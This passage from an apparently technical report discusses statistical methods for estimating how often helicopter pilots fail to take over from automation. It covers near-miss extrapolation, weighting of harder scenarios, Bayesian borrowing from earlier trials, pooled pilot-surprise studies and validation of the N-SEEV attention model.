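Even a perfect estimate of P_t would miss the pilot in the valley, who took the stick within three seconds but flew at the ridge, because her fast response counts as a success. If 3 of 144 pilots respond promptly but wrongly, P_c is about 2.1%. Adding a P_t of 0.8% gives a total risk of 2.9%, most of it from prompt but wrong responses, which latency does not measure.

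The NRC estimates P_c by considering failures to detect, understand, decide, act and coordinate between teams. It multiplies base error rates by weights for conditions such as distraction or poor displays. The base rates come from several sources of human error data, but helicopter testers would have to show that the rates apply in a cockpit. Testers should also avoid counting an alarm the pilot never noticed as both a failure to detect and a very slow response.

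### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme-value theory is a branch of statistics that describes the largest or smallest values in a series. Engineers use it to estimate, for example, a sea level they expect only once in 100 years. In a handoff trial, the extreme values are the near misses, and testers want to know how often a value would be extreme enough to mean a crash.

In *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, Songchitruksa and Tarko estimated crashes from near misses at junctions with traffic lights, where they could compare the estimates with real crashes. They filmed each junction for eight hours and measured the gap between one vehicle leaving a spot and a vehicle on a crossing path reaching it, where a gap of zero means a collision. They divided the film into 15-minute blocks, fitted an extreme-value curve to the shortest gaps in each, and calculated the chance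 that the gap would reach zero. Then they scaled the result up to four years of daytime traffic, about 2,200 times the length of the film.

They compared the estimates with police records of right-angle crashes at 12 junctions. These are five of them.

| Crashes in four years | Estimated crashes | 95% interval for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 36 | 0 to 850 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 to 657 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 to 169 |
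| 7 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| 7 | 387 | 4 to 1,981 |

Songchitruksa and Tarko report a correlation of 0.93 between estimates and crashes after leaving out the junction with the estimate of 387. They call the relationship promising in the abstract of a later journal paper, *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*. But the 0.93 depends heavily on the junction with 18 crashes. The correlation is about 0.64 across the ten junctions left when both are excluded, and about 0.22 across all 12. The actual crash count fell inside the 95% interval at nine junctions, which is less impressive given that one interval runs from 0 to 850.

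Queues probably explain the bad estimate of 387. They often backed up into that junction at peak hours, so vehicles crossed close behind one another. The method treated those short gaps as near-crashes, though they had little to do with how vehicles collide at speed. Songchitruksa and Tarko had filtered out some of the slowest crossings, but the estimate was still far too high.

The same mistake is easy to make with helicopters. A skilled pilot who deliberately clears a ridge by 60 feet to stay hidden is not as close to crashing as a pilot who sees the ridge late. Testers should watch the video of each near miss and ask whether a slightly worse version would have been a failure.

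In the example trial, suppose 14 of the 144 takeovers come closer than 80 feet to the ground, by an average of 8 feet. None comes closer than 50 feet, which would be 30 feet below the threshold. A standard formula for values beyond a threshold, the generalized Pareto distribution, gives the chance that a near miss goes at least x feet below it:

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ sets how quickly the tail thins. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ). The failure rate is the chance from the formula multiplied by 14/144. The table keeps the average at 8 feet and changes only the shape.

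| ξ | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.07% |
| 0 | 0.23% |
| 0.2 | 0.36% |

With 14 near misses, the 95% interval for ξ extends about 0.5 on either side of the estimate, so the testers cannot tell from this trial which of these rows is right. If the 14 came from only four pilots, the estimate would be even less certain. The testers can also repeat the calculation with thresholds of 70 and 90 feet. If the answer changes a lot, the formula does not fit.

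More data would help, but the road study suggests that a handoff trial will rarely have enough. The junction with 18 crashes produced 311 gaps of six seconds or less in eight hours, but its interval still ran from 0 to 850. Songchitruksa and Tarko estimate from simulations that a few weeks of filming would make the method about as precise as three years of crash records. Few armies can run a takeover trial on that scale, so near misses are more useful for learning how pilots nearly fail than for estimating how often they will fail.

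### Flying harder scenarios and weighting the results

Testers can produce more failed takeovers by making the takeovers harder, then adjust the estimated failure rate for how rarely crews will face those conditions. Suppose 5% of sensor failures in service will happen at night and 95% by day. In the example trial, pilots attempt 72 takeovers in each condition and fail 7 at night and none by day.

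The raw failure rate is 7/144, or 4.9%, which far overstates the rate for the mix of day and night takeovers in service. To correct it, testers weight each takeover by its condition's share in service divided by that condition's share in the trial. A night takeover gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and a day takeover gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The weighted rate is 7 × 0.1/144, or about 0.5%.

If the true rates were 10% at night and 0.1% by day, this equal split would be as precise as a trial with 2.4 times as many takeovers in the service mix. But the testers don't know the daytime rate. A single daytime failure would add 1.9/144 to the estimate, raising it from 0.5% to 1.8%. Even 72 daytime takeovers without a failure are consistent with a daytime rate as high as 4.1%. By moving takeovers into the night, the testers learned more about the dangerous condition but less about daytime, the condition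 crews will meet most often.

The weights can also be wrong. If 15% of sensor failures happen at night instead of 5%, the weighted rate is 1.5%, three times the original estimate. A new helicopter has no service record from which to estimate the right share. Testers should therefore publish the rate for each condition, so that the army can recalculate the total when it learns where and when the sensors fail.

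Weighting works for conditions that crews will meet. Sometimes testers instead extrapolate from conditions that crews will hardly ever meet. For example, if crews normally get 20 seconds of warning, testers might measure the failure rate at 8, 10 and 12 seconds, draw a curve through the three points, and extend it to 20.

Estimates from harder conditions can be wrong if those conditions cause a different kind of failure. With 8 seconds available, most pilots who fail may be too slow. With 20 seconds, nearly everyone has time to respond, and those who fail may have misunderstood the turn. A louder alarm could then halve the failures at 8 seconds without reducing those at 20. The curve would predict a safer helicopter, even though the alarm had only fixed a problem that the army's crews seldom have.

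Comparing error types helps testers decide whether to extend the curve. If wrong actions make up 10% of failures at 8 seconds and 60% at 12, the mix is changing and testers should not extend it. They can also predict the failure rate at 14 seconds, then fly enough takeovers at 14 seconds to test the prediction.

### Borrowing from earlier trials

The weight that a Bayesian analysis gives to earlier takeovers is a judgement, but the new results can show whether it was reasonable. Suppose an earlier simulator trial had 2 failures in 300 takeovers and the new trial has 5 in 144. If the prior adds almost nothing else, the estimates are:

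| Weight of the earlier trial | Failures | Takeovers | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 144 | 3.5% |
| Half | 6 | 294 | 2.0% |
| Full | 7 | 444 | 1.6% |

The new trial has 32% of the takeovers, so if both trials had the same failure rate, each of the seven failures would have a 32% chance of falling in it. Five or more would fall there only about 4% of the time. The earlier trial was probably easier in some way, so the army should be wary of the 1.6% and look for how the two trials differed.

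This check works poorly when failures are very rare. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% in the earlier trial and 1% in the new one. About 17% of the time, neither trial would have a failure, and the results would show no evidence of the tenfold difference. If several earlier trials exist, testers can use a hierarchical model, which estimates how much the rates vary between trials and gives the old data less weight when they vary a lot. With only one earlier trial, testers mostly have to guess how much the rates vary.

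Testers could instead borrow the spread of latencies, which the small trial measured badly. This looks safer, because even a trial without failures provides data on spread, so testers can compare the borrowed value with their own. The source still has to be similar to the trial. Borrowing a spread of 0.28 from control rooms gives a failure rate of 0.001%, while borrowing 0.48 from drivers gives 0.6%.

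### Pooling surprises from many studies

Pooling studies gives researchers more first surprises to analyze than a single trial can. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, combined 25 studies in which pilots in realistic simulators met an unexpected event, such as an aircraft on the runway or a warning light. They calculated the miss rate by dividing the number of events pilots missed by the total number of events. They took the terms "black swan" and "gray swan" in the table from the writer Nassim Taleb.

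| Where the event appeared | First event of the study ("black swan") | Later events ("gray swan") |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% missed | 23% missed |
| On a cockpit instrument | 41% missed | 41% missed |

The first-failure effect may not explain all of the drop from 50% to 23%, because the studies in the two columns also differed in other ways. Many of the first events outside the window came from studies of a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the route as a tunnel and tends to keep pilots' eyes inside the cockpit. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the 50% figure.

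The display may have greatly raised the miss rate for first events. In *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009), a conference paper from the same project, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues report that pilots missed 55% of first outside events with the display and 26% without it. The 26% is close to the 23% for later events. If the two papers used much the same flights, the display could explain most of the apparent effect of surprise.

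Pooling assumes that the studies are alike in everything that matters except the condition being compared. Testers can check this by listing the miss rate for every study and recalculating the pooled rate with each study left out in turn. Some of the pooled figures are based on very little data. The 50% miss rate during departure comes from one study with eight pilots. If each pilot met one event, the 95% interval would run from about 16% to 84%.

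For a handoff trial, the pooled rates are a warning about how often pilots overlook things when no alarm draws their attention, but they are not estimates of failed takeovers. A loud takeover request should be much easier to notice than an aircraft on a runway, and a pilot who notices the request can still turn the wrong way.

### Simulating the operator

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing requires each test strategy to include modelling and simulation that supports tests of "infrequent and dangerous conditions", with a plan for validating it. Testers are to combine the live system with simulation to explore failures safely, and their validation must focus on how faithfully this combined environment represents the system and its surroundings. That validation covers much of what a handoff trial needs if real pilots fly the simulator, but if software also plays the pilot,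 the software pilot has to be validated too.

Wickens and colleagues used a model called N-SEEV (noticing, salience, expectancy, effort and value) to predict what pilots would miss. A simulated eye moves to a new place on a drawing of the cockpit about twice a second. It tends to go to places that stand out, change often or show important information, and it avoids long movements. When an event appears, the model counts a miss if the eye does not reach it within 7.5 seconds. The researchers ran each condition 1,000 times to get a miss rate.

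The scan rate and the 7.5-second cut-off came from fitting the model to an earlier experiment, where its predictions then correlated with the results at more than 0.97. Because the model was tuned to those results, that correlation is not evidence of how well it predicts new ones. The comparison with the pooled studies is a harder test. Across six conditions, the correlation between predicted and observed miss rates was 0.73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rates, and four were within 7.

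With only six points, though, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.97. The researchers also knew the pooled results when they chose which conditions to model, and they acknowledge that critics could object to the selection.

Wickens and colleagues then predicted miss rates for cockpit procedures that did not exist yet. In one procedure, pilots themselves keep their distance from other aircraft, using a traffic display. The model predicted that they would miss 62% of surprising events outside the window, and 83% if they were also dealing with an engine failure. These predictions are a good reason to test the procedure with pilots, though they would be a poor substitute for the tests. Sebok and Wickens (2013), in *Review of Pilot Performance and Pilot-Automation Interaction Models in Support of NextGen*, similarly describe how models can add to trials with pilots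 and help narrow down what those trials need to cover.

Running the model a million times instead of 1,000 would remove nearly all the random variation in its answer, but it would not reduce the error from its assumptions. N-SEEV also models only noticing, so it could help a designer decide where to put the takeover light but cannot represent a pilot who sees the light and does not know why the helicopter is turning.

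A fair check of the model records its prediction before any pilot flies the condition. Suppose it predicts that 40% of pilots will miss a takeover light on the side panel and 10% will miss one above the main display. Twenty-four pilots then fly with the side-panel light and no tone, and 10 miss it. The observed rate is 42%, with a 95% interval from 22% to 63%. This result agrees with the predicted 40% and rules out 10%, which is enough to reject the side panel. It would not support a claim that pilots miss the light above the main display in only one takeover in 1,000.
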